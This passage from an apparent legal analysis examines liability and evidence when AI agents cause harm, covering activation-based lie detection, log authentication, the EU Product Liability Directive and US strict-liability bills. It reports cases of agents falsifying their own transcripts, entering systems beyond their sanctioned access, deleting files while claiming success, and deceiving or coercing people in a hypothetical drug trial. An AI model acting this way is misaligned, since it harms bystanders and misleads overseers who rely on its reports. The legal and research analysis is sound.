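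*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, gives more reason for caution. They tested three lie-detection techniques on about 73,000 honest and dishonest responses from four open-weight models. The techniques systematically missed some kinds of lies, especially when a reader couldn't tell from the transcript alone that the model had lied, which is when a court would most need an activation reading.

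All these studies rely on researchers knowing the truth, usually because they gave the model the fact it lied about or a reason to lie. Nobody knows whether Mythos 5 had a settled belief about the internet. A tool that reliably detects lies that researchers set up may still give meaningless results if the model had no such belief.

### Lie detection by brain scan

American courts have faced a similar problem with human beings. In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), the federal Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a brain scan offered as proof of honesty. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided care in nursing homes, was on trial for fraudulent billing. He said any errors were honest mistakes, so his state of mind was central. He hired a company that used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to test whether he was telling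 the truth.

The first scan indicated that Semrau was telling the truth. The second, about a different set of bills, indicated that he was lying. The company's expert blamed fatigue, scanned him again and got a favourable result. The expert conceded that he could not tell whether any particular answer was true, only whether Semrau was truthful overall.

The trial court accepted that scientists had tested the technique and published the results. But they had tested it mostly on volunteers who had little to lose, so nobody knew how often it was wrong when someone faced prison. The expert had apparently broken his own protocol by repeating the unfavourable scan, and other scientists did not accept the technique for use in court. The Sixth Circuit upheld the exclusion on these grounds. It also upheld it under Rule 403, which lets judges keep out evidence whose value is substantially outweighed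 by the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion, partly because prosecutors had not known about the scans in advance and Semrau could have kept a bad result to himself.

Laboratory results from the time show why the error rate mattered. In a 2009 study, Kozel and colleagues used brain scans to correctly identify all nine participants who had committed a staged act of sabotage, but only five of the fifteen who had not. A single accuracy figure would hide how much better such a test is at catching liars than at clearing innocent people.

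### Applying the *Daubert* factors to activation readings

Activation readings are easier to test than brain scans. Researchers can train a model to have a secret, check whether a tool finds it, and repeat the test thousands of times on identical copies. They can't test a psychologist's assessments this way. But an expert must still connect those tests to the incident. A tool's success at finding a planted secret in one model only weakly supports an opinion about what a different model believed thirty hours into a hacking exercise.

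The error rate is the biggest weakness. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured one for their probe, but only on their own tests. A judge would also want to know how often autoencoders produce false details on models and tasks like those in the lawsuit. An overall rate might not be enough, because the judge would need to know separately, as with Kozel's volunteers, how often the tool misses real doubts and how often it reports doubts that aren't there.

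Peer review could count for or against admitting a model's internals as evidence. Researchers publish a great deal about interpretability, much of it peer-reviewed at conferences, but the evidence in a lawsuit will often come from a company's own investigation, as it did for Mythos 5. *Daubert* does not require publication, and a review by outsiders with full access, like the one METR has agreed to conduct, might reassure a judge more than publication in a journal would.

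There are hardly any standards for this kind of evidence. When Anthropic searched autoencoder output for signs that a model was rationalising, it ran the tool five times on each answer and counted the answer if at least three runs flagged ten or more tokens. That is a sensible way to ignore one-off errors, but Anthropic chose the thresholds itself. Requiring two runs or five would have produced a different total, and an opposing expert would ask whether the investigators had tried other thresholds first. A party could largely answer this objection by fixing the thresholds before looking at the incident.

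General acceptance depends on what the expert claims. Most researchers would accept that activations contain information about what a model is processing, but far fewer would accept that a paragraph from an autoencoder reveals what the model believed. An opposing lawyer would quote Anthropic's description of its own readings of Mythos 5 as inconclusive.

Resampling would do better on most of these factors, because the expert reports how often the model did something without having to interpret its internal state. An opposing expert with the same access can repeat the runs. Anthropic cautions that the results are sensitive to how investigators run the experiment, but each side could vary the details and show the judge whether the result changed.

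### Authenticating the record

However good the tool, its results are useless if the transcript is wrong. Rule 901 sets a low standard for authenticity: a party must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party claims it is. For records from an electronic process, Rule 902(13) accepts a written certificate from a qualified person instead of live testimony. The Advisory Committee stresses that such a certificate establishes authenticity, not reliability.

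An AI agent's logs can be harder to trust than ordinary computer logs because the agent may have falsified them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. A claimant would therefore want logs from a separate system that the agent could not alter, such as the network equipment that carried its commands. Even a genuine record may be incomplete, since the investigators acknowledged that their data lacked a small fraction of the agents' communications.

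The committee has drafted another rule, 901(c), for evidence that may have been fabricated with generative AI. A party challenging an item would first have to present enough evidence for a jury to find that it was fabricated. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee had forged videos in mind, but the draft's wording covers text and fabrication "in whole or in part", so it could arguably apply to an agent that falsified its own log.

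The committee is holding this draft in reserve because judges have rarely faced the problem. *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Until the rule changes, a court would probably let a jury see a transcript with a few false entries and decide how much weight to give it.

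### Preserving and inspecting the model

Companies do not normally save a model's activations, so an expert has to recreate them by running the same weights on the exact text the model processed. If a developer deletes the weights of a research model it never released, nobody can recreate its activations or re-run the incident, even with complete logs.

Fifteen state attorneys general tried to prevent such a loss after the Hugging Face attack. In an August 3 letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they told OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the unreleased model, along with ten other categories of material, and warned of sanctions for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reported that OpenAI promised the officials a technical report. Later that month, Alabama ordered the company to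 hand over materials about the model.

Neither list of demands names weights. But the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) defines documents partly by reference to Federal Rule 1001, which covers numbers recorded in any manner. Weights are numbers, so the subpoena very probably includes them. A lawyer drafting the next such letter would be wise to name them anyway, along with the model's instructions, tools and settings.

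Courts can order companies to preserve large amounts of data. The Regulatory Review's *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation* describes an order that made OpenAI keep all ChatGPT user logs, including those users had deleted. If a party to a federal lawsuit loses electronic evidence it should have kept, the judge can order measures to cure the harm, but can tell jurors to presume the evidence was unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A developer that carelessly deleted a retired model might therefore escape that presumption, even though the claimant would lose the same evidence as if the deletion had been deliberate.

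Preserving a model's internals is of little use without access to them. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model with a concealed aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages as an ordinary customer can, failed. An injured person's expert would usually start with the same limited access as the fourth team.

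Even invited investigators face limits on what they can publish. OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, let Wijk and colleagues publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the chain of thought, but they can't check its interpretation of the activations. A judge could let the claimant's expert examine the weights under a confidentiality order, as judges often do with secret source code, and European courts will also have powers to order disclosure. Under the Advisory Committee's draft note on Rule 707, judges would also consider whether the opposing side had access to the system.

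Cost is another obstacle. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI gave them free. The photographer could not spend that much to recover an archive worth $50,000, and her opponent would have little reason to pay for her.

### The arguments for and against admission

The most persuasive argument for admitting activation readings is that jurors may be worse off without them. The jury will probably see the chain of thought, in which an agent may say hundreds of times that its target is simulated. Activation readings are one of the few ways to check that account without relying on the model's honesty. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court described cross-examination and contrary evidence as the traditional ways to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence. They could work well here if both sides can run the same tool on the same record and show the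 jury where it fails.

One reason to exclude an activation reading is that it can seem much more certain than it is. An autoencoder produces fluent English, and a juror who reads that "the network is real" may mistake another network's guess for the model's private thought. The developer also controls the weights, so it could run many readings in private and present only the helpful ones, much as Semrau could have kept quiet about an unfavourable scan. The only available error rates come from experiments unlike the incident.

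For now, the argument against admitting readings of a model's internals is stronger if the expert wants to use them to testify that the agent knew its target was real. It is weaker if the readings only help explain why the expert chose certain experiments, or if they come from the developer's own pre-release tests and the claimant offers them to prove the developer had notice. A judge could admit them for those purposes and tell jurors not to treat them as a record of the agent's beliefs.

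A claimant with access to the weights often has a better option, which is to re-run the agent. The photographer's expert could run it 1,000 times with her name displayed prominently before the deletion and 1,000 times with it hidden. If the agent deleted the folder equally often in both sets, a model that detected names more reliably would probably not have saved her archive, and she would have to propose a different design. The jury could reach that conclusion without deciding what the agent believed.

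## The European Union's Product Liability Directive

A claimant who cannot afford to re-run an AI agent may never learn why it harmed her. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will soon allow consumers to win without explaining why an agent acted as it did, though a business harmed by the same agent will usually have no claim under it. The directive treats software as a product, allows courts to order the software's maker to hand over evidence, and sets out when courts must presume that the software was defective.

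### When and where it applies

The directive replaces a law from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text said December 9, which would have left products released on that day under neither law, so the EU corrected the date in May 2026. Older products stay under the old law, but a software update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release. An agent first sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if its maker replaces the model inside it.

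Governments have to write a directive into national law, and many are late. In late summer 2026, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve of the other 24 member states had draft laws, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. Germany has since finished, with its parliament passing the law on October 8, while Austria still had only a ministry's draft on December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Sweden's parliament planned to vote in late November on a law that would start on January 1, 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

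When a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, claimants are affected because a consumer generally cannot enforce a directive itself against a private company. The country's courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive, but only as far as the wording of that law allows.

### Products and their makers

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. American courts still disagree on whether software is a product. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

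Under the directive, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective merely because its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The directive clearly covers an agent that deletes files, because running the software causes the harm. If an agent only gave the same advice as the newspaper, its maker could argue that the harm came from information. The claimant would reply that defective software had produced the advice, and no court has yet decided the question under the new law.

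The directive defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, has it made, or sells it under their own name. A shop that puts its brand on another company's agent is therefore liable as if it had built the agent. The developer of the underlying model can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. When both are liable, the victim can claim the whole loss from either, and the two companies then settle their shares between themselves. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

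Januschewsky thinks a business does not become a manufacturer merely by using AI internally. If so, the directive would give no claim against a deployer such as the hosting firm in the photographer's case. But a deployer could become liable as a manufacturer if it retrained the agent for a new and riskier purpose without the maker's consent.

### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The expectation is that of the public at large rather than what one buyer hoped for, and the standard resembles the American consumer-expectation test. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use. According to the recitals, the numbered reasons printed before the articles, foreseeable use can include misuse caused by a lack of concentration, and listing every possible side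 effect does not make an unsafe product safe.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the recitals, a maker that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Matthias, by contrast, concluded that the maker of his learning elevator should not be held responsible.

A company that can still send updates to an agent still controls it, so a court can judge the agent by what the public was entitled to expect after the sale. A court judges a kettle's safety as of the sale, because its maker loses control of it then. The company behind an agent also cannot escape liability by proving that the defect came from one of its updates, or that the agent became unsafe only because the company failed to supply a necessary one. However, releasing a better version does not by itself make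 the earlier one defective.

An older ruling could help people harmed by agents that fail only occasionally. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), according to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, the Court of Justice held that when a group of pacemakers had a much higher failure rate than normal, courts could treat any pacemaker in the group as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. The directive's recitals keep this approach for products from the same series. It suits agents better than the American malfunction doctrine does, because copies of a model are identical. But it is hard to decide what failure rate is normal for an agent.

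### Disclosure and the presumptions

The claimant starts with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must then order disclosure, but only of what is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may see a document, and can require the maker to present technical material in an understandable form.

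The recitals extend disclosure to documents that the maker has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has, such as a summary of all earlier complaints about deleted files. It is less clear that a court could make the maker re-run the agent with facts changed, since that would produce new evidence.

If certain facts are established, the court must presume others:

| Facts established | What the court presumes |
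|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

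The maker can rebut each of these presumptions, so it has a reason to re-run the agent voluntarily if it expects favourable results.

The last row matters most for AI agents. The recitals name machine learning as a technology that can make proof excessively difficult. Their example is a claimant who could prove a causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She does not have to provide that explanation, or explain which features of the system make the proof hard. A court could therefore reach a verdict without the activation readings and expert disputes that an American judge might face.

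The claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is "likely", a term the directive does not define. This standard is meant to be easier to meet than the usual one in many European countries. If an agent deletes the wrong folder three times as often as an acceptably safe one would, there is a two-thirds chance that the excess risk was responsible for any given deletion. German courts normally require proof beyond reasonable doubt, even in civil cases, so a two-thirds chance would ordinarily fail there, but it should be enough to make the causal link "likely" under the directive.

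European courts had already moved in this direction. Mondaq describes a 2017 ruling, *Sanofi Pasteur*, that let judges infer a vaccine's defect and its role in an illness from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. Under the directive, judges must make the presumption when its conditions are met. Those conditions may vary by country. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals used less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", and doubted whether the directive allows this.

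### A claim over deleted family files

Suppose Lena, a teacher in Hamburg, buys a household agent in February 2027, a month after a Munich company released it. She asks it to remove duplicate files from her home computer. It also deletes the originals, including twelve years of family photographs, and reports that it has freed 400 gigabytes. A recovery firm charges her €1,800 and restores most of the deleted files.

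Lena can claim the €1,800, because the directive covers the destruction of private data and the cost of restoring it. Januschewsky notes that the new rules also abolish a €500 deduction that applied to property damage. If she could have restored everything from a backup for free, she would normally have had no financial loss to claim. The directive leaves compensation for non-financial losses to national law, and German law mostly limits it to injuries to a person's body, health or freedom. Lena would therefore probably get nothing for the sentimental value of the photographs that could not be recovered.

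She gives the court her instruction, the agent's report and a list of the missing files. This evidence makes her claim plausible, so the court orders the company to disclose its logs, its pre-release tests and any similar complaints. The logs contain the delete command, and the tests show that the agent deleted originals in 4 of 1,000 attempts to remove duplicates.

Lena first argues that this was an obvious malfunction, like a glass bottle that explodes in someone's hand. The company replies that her instruction was ambiguous and that all such agents make occasional mistakes. If the court is unsure, Lena can argue instead that the defect is too difficult to prove. Her expert cannot tell whether the agent mistook the originals for copies or deleted them because it treated freeing more space as success. Lena does not have to choose between these explanations. If the court finds from the test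 results and complaints that the agent was probably less safe than the public is entitled to expect, it presumes a defect. Lena can then easily prove causation from the logs.

The company's main defence is that nobody could have foreseen this behaviour. That is not enough by itself. The company must prove that the defect was undiscoverable given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. What the company itself knew is irrelevant, and in this case its own tests had found the problem. Even if it had skipped them, a failure rate of 0.4% would have produced at least one deletion in a batch of 1,000 tests with a probability of

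1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

Such a batch would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million failure, but a million simulated runs would have a 63% chance of exposing it. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and its wording makes no allowance for the cost of looking. It should therefore fail for most defects that simulation can reveal. A maker would have a better chance if the agent went wrong only in circumstances that nobody yet knew how to simulate. Reed Smith reports that Germany is keeping this defence for nearly all products, while Finland will continue to exclude it.

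The company's terms of service cap its liability at one month's subscription, but the cap does not affect Lena's claim, although a similar term in PocketOS's contract with Anysphere might have bound PocketOS. A court could reduce Lena's damages if her own carelessness contributed to the loss, for instance if she ignored an update that would have prevented it.

The directive does not let a manufacturer reduce the damages it owes because a third party was also at fault. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed the *Benavides* victims their full loss of $129 million, instead of the third it owed under Florida law, and could have tried to recover part of the money from the driver.

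### The same deletion at a business

If the same agent wiped the records of a bakery that was a limited company, the bakery would have no claim, because the directive compensates only natural persons. A self-employed baker is a natural person but would also have no claim, because the records were used for professional purposes. The rule is stricter for data than for objects, so the directive covers a laptop used for both work and family life but not a file used for both. The recitals justify the data rule as a way to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits.

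The photographer whose archive the hosting firm's agent deleted would lose for the same reason, although product liability usually protects bystanders like her. She could claim only for any private pictures in the folder. PocketOS and Hugging Face would have no claim because they are companies. Hugging Face would face a further obstacle because OpenAI had never released the research model behind most of the attack. A maker is not liable for a product that it has neither placed on the EU market nor put into service there.

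The directive does not cover purely financial loss, even for consumers. If Lena's agent booked the wrong flight for €900, she would have to rely on her contract or other national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive covers harm to people but not lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses from its AI agent.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Businesses and others not covered by the product rules usually have to prove negligence or another form of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume that a defendant who refused had breached its duty of care.

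It would also have created a presumption of causation. A claimant would still have had to prove the defendant's fault and that the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, had caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the fault had influenced the output or the failure, if this was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only when the court found the link between the two excessively difficult to prove.

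For example, the photographer might prove that the developer had skipped a legally required safety test meant to prevent such deletions, but still struggle to show that skipping the test caused this deletion. The presumption would have supplied that causal link unless the developer rebutted it. It could also have helped a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system, because discrimination by itself falls outside the product directive.

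In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The argument resumed in the European Parliament in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and people hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, answered that the AI Act, the EU's main safety rules for AI, was already a full rulebook.

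Van Sparrentak's comparison supports the product directive, which already treats AI software much like a charger, more than it supports reviving a proposal about fault. But she also wants new rules to cover testing and development, where the attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also describes a debate that now extends to harm that occurs before a product goes on sale.

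Kokalari's answer is incomplete because the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but does not give injured people a right to damages. The stronger argument against revival is that consumers can now bring product claims without proving fault, so a second set of rules might add more complexity than protection. However, those claims would not help a business harmed by a careless deployer.

### Does "defect" bring back reasonable care?

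The directive describes its system as liability without fault, but deciding whether a product is defective can still involve a judgement about reasonable care. In 1985, William Landes and Richard Posner made this point about American design-defect cases, and it applies in Europe too.

The EU's test does not mention costs or alternative designs, but national courts have considered both. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a case about a car whose side airbags had inflated when it drove over rough ground. The court asked whether a safer design had been possible and reasonable given its cost, which is close to Hand's formula.

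A judge faces the same problem with an agent because every agent makes mistakes. Suppose a household agent does a million jobs a year and wipes private files in 100 of them, at an average loss of €2,000, or €200,000 in total. An extra check would cost €60,000 a year and prevent half the deletions. If the maker had to pay for every deletion, it would buy the check because its payments would fall by €100,000. It would still pay for the other 50 deletions and include that cost in its price.

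Under a defect rule, the result depends on the failure rate courts accept. If they accept 1 in 10,000, the maker owes nothing, so liability gives it no reason to buy the check. If they accept only 1 in 20,000, the maker buys the check, but the remaining 50 victims bear their own losses. Customers may then use the agent too much, because its price doesn't reflect those losses.

This result is defensible. Some customers could prevent a loss more cheaply than the maker, perhaps by keeping a backup, and a maker that paid for every loss would charge careful customers for the losses of careless ones. The defect requirement also leaves claimants better off than negligence does, because Lena did not have to identify a careless decision by the company, and proof that it had tested the agent thoroughly would not have been a defence.

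Public expectations are a poor way to set an acceptable failure rate, however. People who trust agents too much might expect a level of safety that no maker can provide. If agents kept deleting files, people might come to expect it, and makers could argue that their own bad record had lowered the standard. A judge could reject that argument based on the words "entitled to expect", but those words do not specify what failure rate is acceptable.

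If regulators set maximum failure rates in advance, a claimant who proved that an agent exceeded one would benefit from the presumption of defect. Without such limits, courts will have to work out when a software error justifies compensation. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects German courts to do this.

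## Bills and proposals for strict liability

A judge applying the EU directive still has to decide how safe an agent ought to be. In 2025 two Rhode Island legislators proposed a bill that would instead compare the agent's conduct with a person's. If a model harmed a bystander by doing something that would be a tort or a crime if a person did it, its developer would be liable, however careful the developer had been. The bill died in committee, but few other proposals deal so directly with harm that no person intended.

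### The Rhode Island bill

Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored the bill as S 358 in the Senate and H 5224 in the House. Their announcement, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), says the bill is meant for victims who have no claim against the user, because the user was neither malicious nor careless, and who would struggle to prove that the developer was negligent.

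The House text, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million, and versions derived from them. Only someone who was not using the model can claim, and defamation is excluded. The claimant has to prove two things:

- The model caused the injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it.
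- Neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

A human technician who erased a stranger's archive without checking whose it was would have been careless. The photographer could therefore meet the first condition without finding a fault in the model's training or proposing a safer design, which the *Benavides* plaintiffs had to do for Tesla's car. The developer's own care is irrelevant, but the model's conduct must still fall below a human standard. This resembles an employer's vicarious liability for an employee.

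### The model's state of mind

Many torts and most serious crimes require intent or knowledge, so the bill needs a way to apply them to software. If a person who took similar actions in similar circumstances would have had the required state of mind, the court presumes that the model had it too. The developer can overcome this presumption only with evidence that persuades the judge or jury. The developer cannot argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

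This would have spared Hugging Face most of the dispute over what OpenAI's agents intended. A person who used someone else's credentials to enter a company's servers would almost certainly have known they had no right to be there. To prove that its agents believed something else, OpenAI would have to find an expert and satisfy the court that the expert's methods were reliable. It makes sense to put that burden on the developer, because the developer holds the weights and the logs.

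The presumption would be weaker in the case of Claude Mythos 5, because the "similar circumstances" presumably include the instruction that the exercise was offline, and a person who had read that might not have meant to attack anyone real. The security firm whose database the model entered could instead claim negligence, since a careful engineer would eventually have stopped and checked.

The bill is awkward to apply when a laboratory tests its own model, because the developer is then also the user. If OpenAI could reasonably have anticipated the attack, it would not be strictly liable for it. But a company that relied on this defence would come close to admitting negligence, and Hugging Face could plead both strict liability and negligence.

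### Users' knowledge and the developer's defences

The second condition leaves deliberate and careless misuse to existing law, but its wording also excludes from strict liability some cases in which the user did nothing wrong. Suppose the documentation warns that the agent deletes the wrong folder in two jobs out of a thousand, and the hosting firm takes every reasonable precaution. The developer is not strictly liable, because the firm could have anticipated a deletion. The firm was not negligent, so the photographer recovers nothing. A developer could leave more victims without compensation by publishing longer warnings.

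Even if the claimant proves both conditions, the developer has a defence if it can show that the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. The developer of a driverless car would have this defence if the car hit a child who ran out too late for any careful driver to stop. Another defence covers a "capabilities failure", in which the model falls short of what its user wanted but does nothing that would be a tort or crime if a human did it. An example would be a medical system that misses a tumour too faint for a competent radiologist to see.

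Both defences overlap with what the claimant has to prove. This could matter when the evidence is evenly balanced, because one clause puts the burden of proof on the claimant and another puts it on the developer.

### The 2026 version and other states

The Senate Judiciary Committee held S 358 for further study on March 18, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). Carson tried again in February 2026 with H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). The new bill drops the size threshold and lets users as well as bystanders bring claims, so a company like PocketOS could use it. It denies a claim only if the user or an intermediary intended the conduct or caused it through negligence. The photographer would therefore have a claim against the developer even if the hosting firm had read the warning, as long as the firm had been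 careful.

But H 8052 would also leave some victims worse off than they are under current law, because it makes the two defences absolute, so that they defeat claims under the common law and existing statutes too. For example, a driverless car might brake as fast as a careful human, but more slowly than it would have with a cheap fix its maker rejected. At present, an injured pedestrian can argue that leaving out the fix was a design defect. Under H 8052, the maker could defeat that claim by proving that the car had driven as well as a careful person.

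On March 26, a committee held this bill for further study as well (BillTrack50, *RI H8052*, 2026). In July, Castro listed it among the session's failures in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI* (2026).

The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced in June 2025, is a near copy of the 2025 bill. It keeps the threshold, the limit to non-users and the presumption about mental states, but does not cover models made by fine-tuning (further training) an existing one. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) lists a return to committee in January 2026 as the last recorded step.

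Other states have considered different rules. Vermont's H.792 would hold developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, according to BillTrack50 (2026). A Missouri House bill would make the owner or user responsible for harm an AI system causes, and the developer liable only for negligence or a defect. The Missouri bill would leave the photographer with a claim against the hosting firm, which Rhode Island's sponsors thought would usually be blameless.

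### How strict liability changes what a firm does

A firm can take the same precautions under negligence as under strict liability but make different decisions about how much to use an agent. Lawyers call this the activity-level argument, which the economist Steven Shavell set out in 1980.

The hosting firm's confirmation check cost $20,000 and cut the chance of a $5 million loss from 1% to 0.2%. After this reasonable care, an expected loss of

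0.002 × $5,000,000 = $10,000

remains each time the agent does such a job. If a run is worth $7,000 to the firm after it has paid for the check and its other costs, the firm goes ahead under negligence, because a careful firm owes nothing for the remaining accidents. Society loses $3,000 on average. Under strict liability the firm would have to count the $10,000 itself, so it would cancel the run. A run worth $12,000 would go ahead under either rule, but the photographer would receive compensation only under strict liability.

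A court could in theory call the $7,000 run negligent because it was not worth the risk, but courts rarely reason this way, as Weil (2025) explains in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224*. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth making or a smaller car would have done. Weil, a law professor who supported the Rhode Island bill, expects them to ask similarly narrow questions about AI, such as whether the developer left out a well-established safety technique. If the established techniques are inadequate, a developer can use all of them and still impose a large risk on strangers.

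The Rhode Island bill would have only part of this effect. If a careful technician could have made half of the remaining deletions, the developer would expect to pay $5,000 per run, and the $7,000 run would go ahead. The bill also holds the developer liable, but the hosting firm decides whether to run the agent. The firm would notice the risk only if the developer passed it on in the price.

### Older forms of strict liability

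Courts could reach a similar result without a new statute by extending American law's strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the Restatement (Third), such an activity must be uncommon and must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Using an agent to tidy disks would probably meet neither condition. A laboratory's testing of thousands of agents on hacking, with their filters off, is much less common, but a court might not consider a break-in to a server physical harm.

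*Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990) would be another obstacle. A rail car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and the appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. To get around this decision, Hugging Face would have to show that even careful laboratories cannot reliably contain their agents. If a court were about to infer negligence from the escape, OpenAI might want to make the same argument, but doing so would strengthen the case for strict liability.

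The rules on animals offer a closer analogy. Kahn (2026) notes in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that in many places a tiger's owner is liable for anyone it hurts, even if the owner took precautions. At common law, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if they knew or had reason to know that the dog had a dangerous tendency abnormal for its kind. Applying the dog rule to agents would make pre-release tests decisive, but a developer could argue that occasionally deleting the wrong file is normal for agents. Owners of cattle are usually strictly liable for damage the animals do when they stray onto a neighbour's land, a situation much like what happened to Hugging Face.

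A rule based on employment would normally hold the deployer liable, because the deployer directs the agent's work. This would help the photographer, who knows which firm ran the agent but may not know who trained the model.

A compensation fund would avoid the choice between companies. Since the 1980s, a tax on each dose of vaccine in the United States has funded a scheme that compensates people for certain injuries, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. A similar levy on agents could pay the photographer quickly, even if the developer had gone bankrupt. But if every developer paid the same levy per run, none would save money by making its agent safer. The levy would have to rise with each developer's accident record, so someone would still have to decide which developer was responsible for each accident.

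### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability does little about a disaster so large that no company could pay for it. A developer with $50 billion would lose the same amount in a $100 billion accident as in a $10 trillion one. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil therefore proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that suggest a company narrowly avoided an uninsurable disaster.

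He gives the example of an AI system that is assigned to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The victims' losses are modest, but the incident shows that the developer released a system that would harm people to achieve its goal, and a more capable system with the same tendency might have done much worse.

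A simplified calculation gives an idea of the amounts involved. Suppose each deployment of a system carries a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $1 million. If it also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller, revealing accident, a court could make the developer face the full risk by awarding

$1,000,000 / 0.01 = $100,000,000

in punitive damages after each such accident. Weil would award the most where precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

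This is a large departure from current law, which generally reserves punitive damages for malice, recklessness or something similar. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. If the clinical trial did $2 million of harm, Weil's award would be fifty times that.

The larger problem is the estimate of one in a million, because nobody knows how to measure such a probability. An expert who put it at one in 100,000 would multiply the award by ten. Large penalties could also discourage companies from disclosing near misses. Anthropic found the early Opus 4.6 incident by searching its own transcripts, and it would have had less reason to look if the discovery could have cost it $100 million. Weil's reasoning about incentives is sound, but his proposal would need strict reporting duties and a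 better way to estimate the risk.

### Objections to strict liability

Business groups' most common objection is that strict liability would slow innovation. Strict liability can stop useful work. If the $7,000 run also brought the hosting firm's customers $5,000 of benefits that the firm couldn't charge for, its total value would be $12,000, more than the expected harm, but the firm would still cancel it. Weil replies that liability would steer developers towards uses whose benefits easily exceed the cost of occasional accidents. This holds for benefits that customers pay for, but less so for basic research or free tools.

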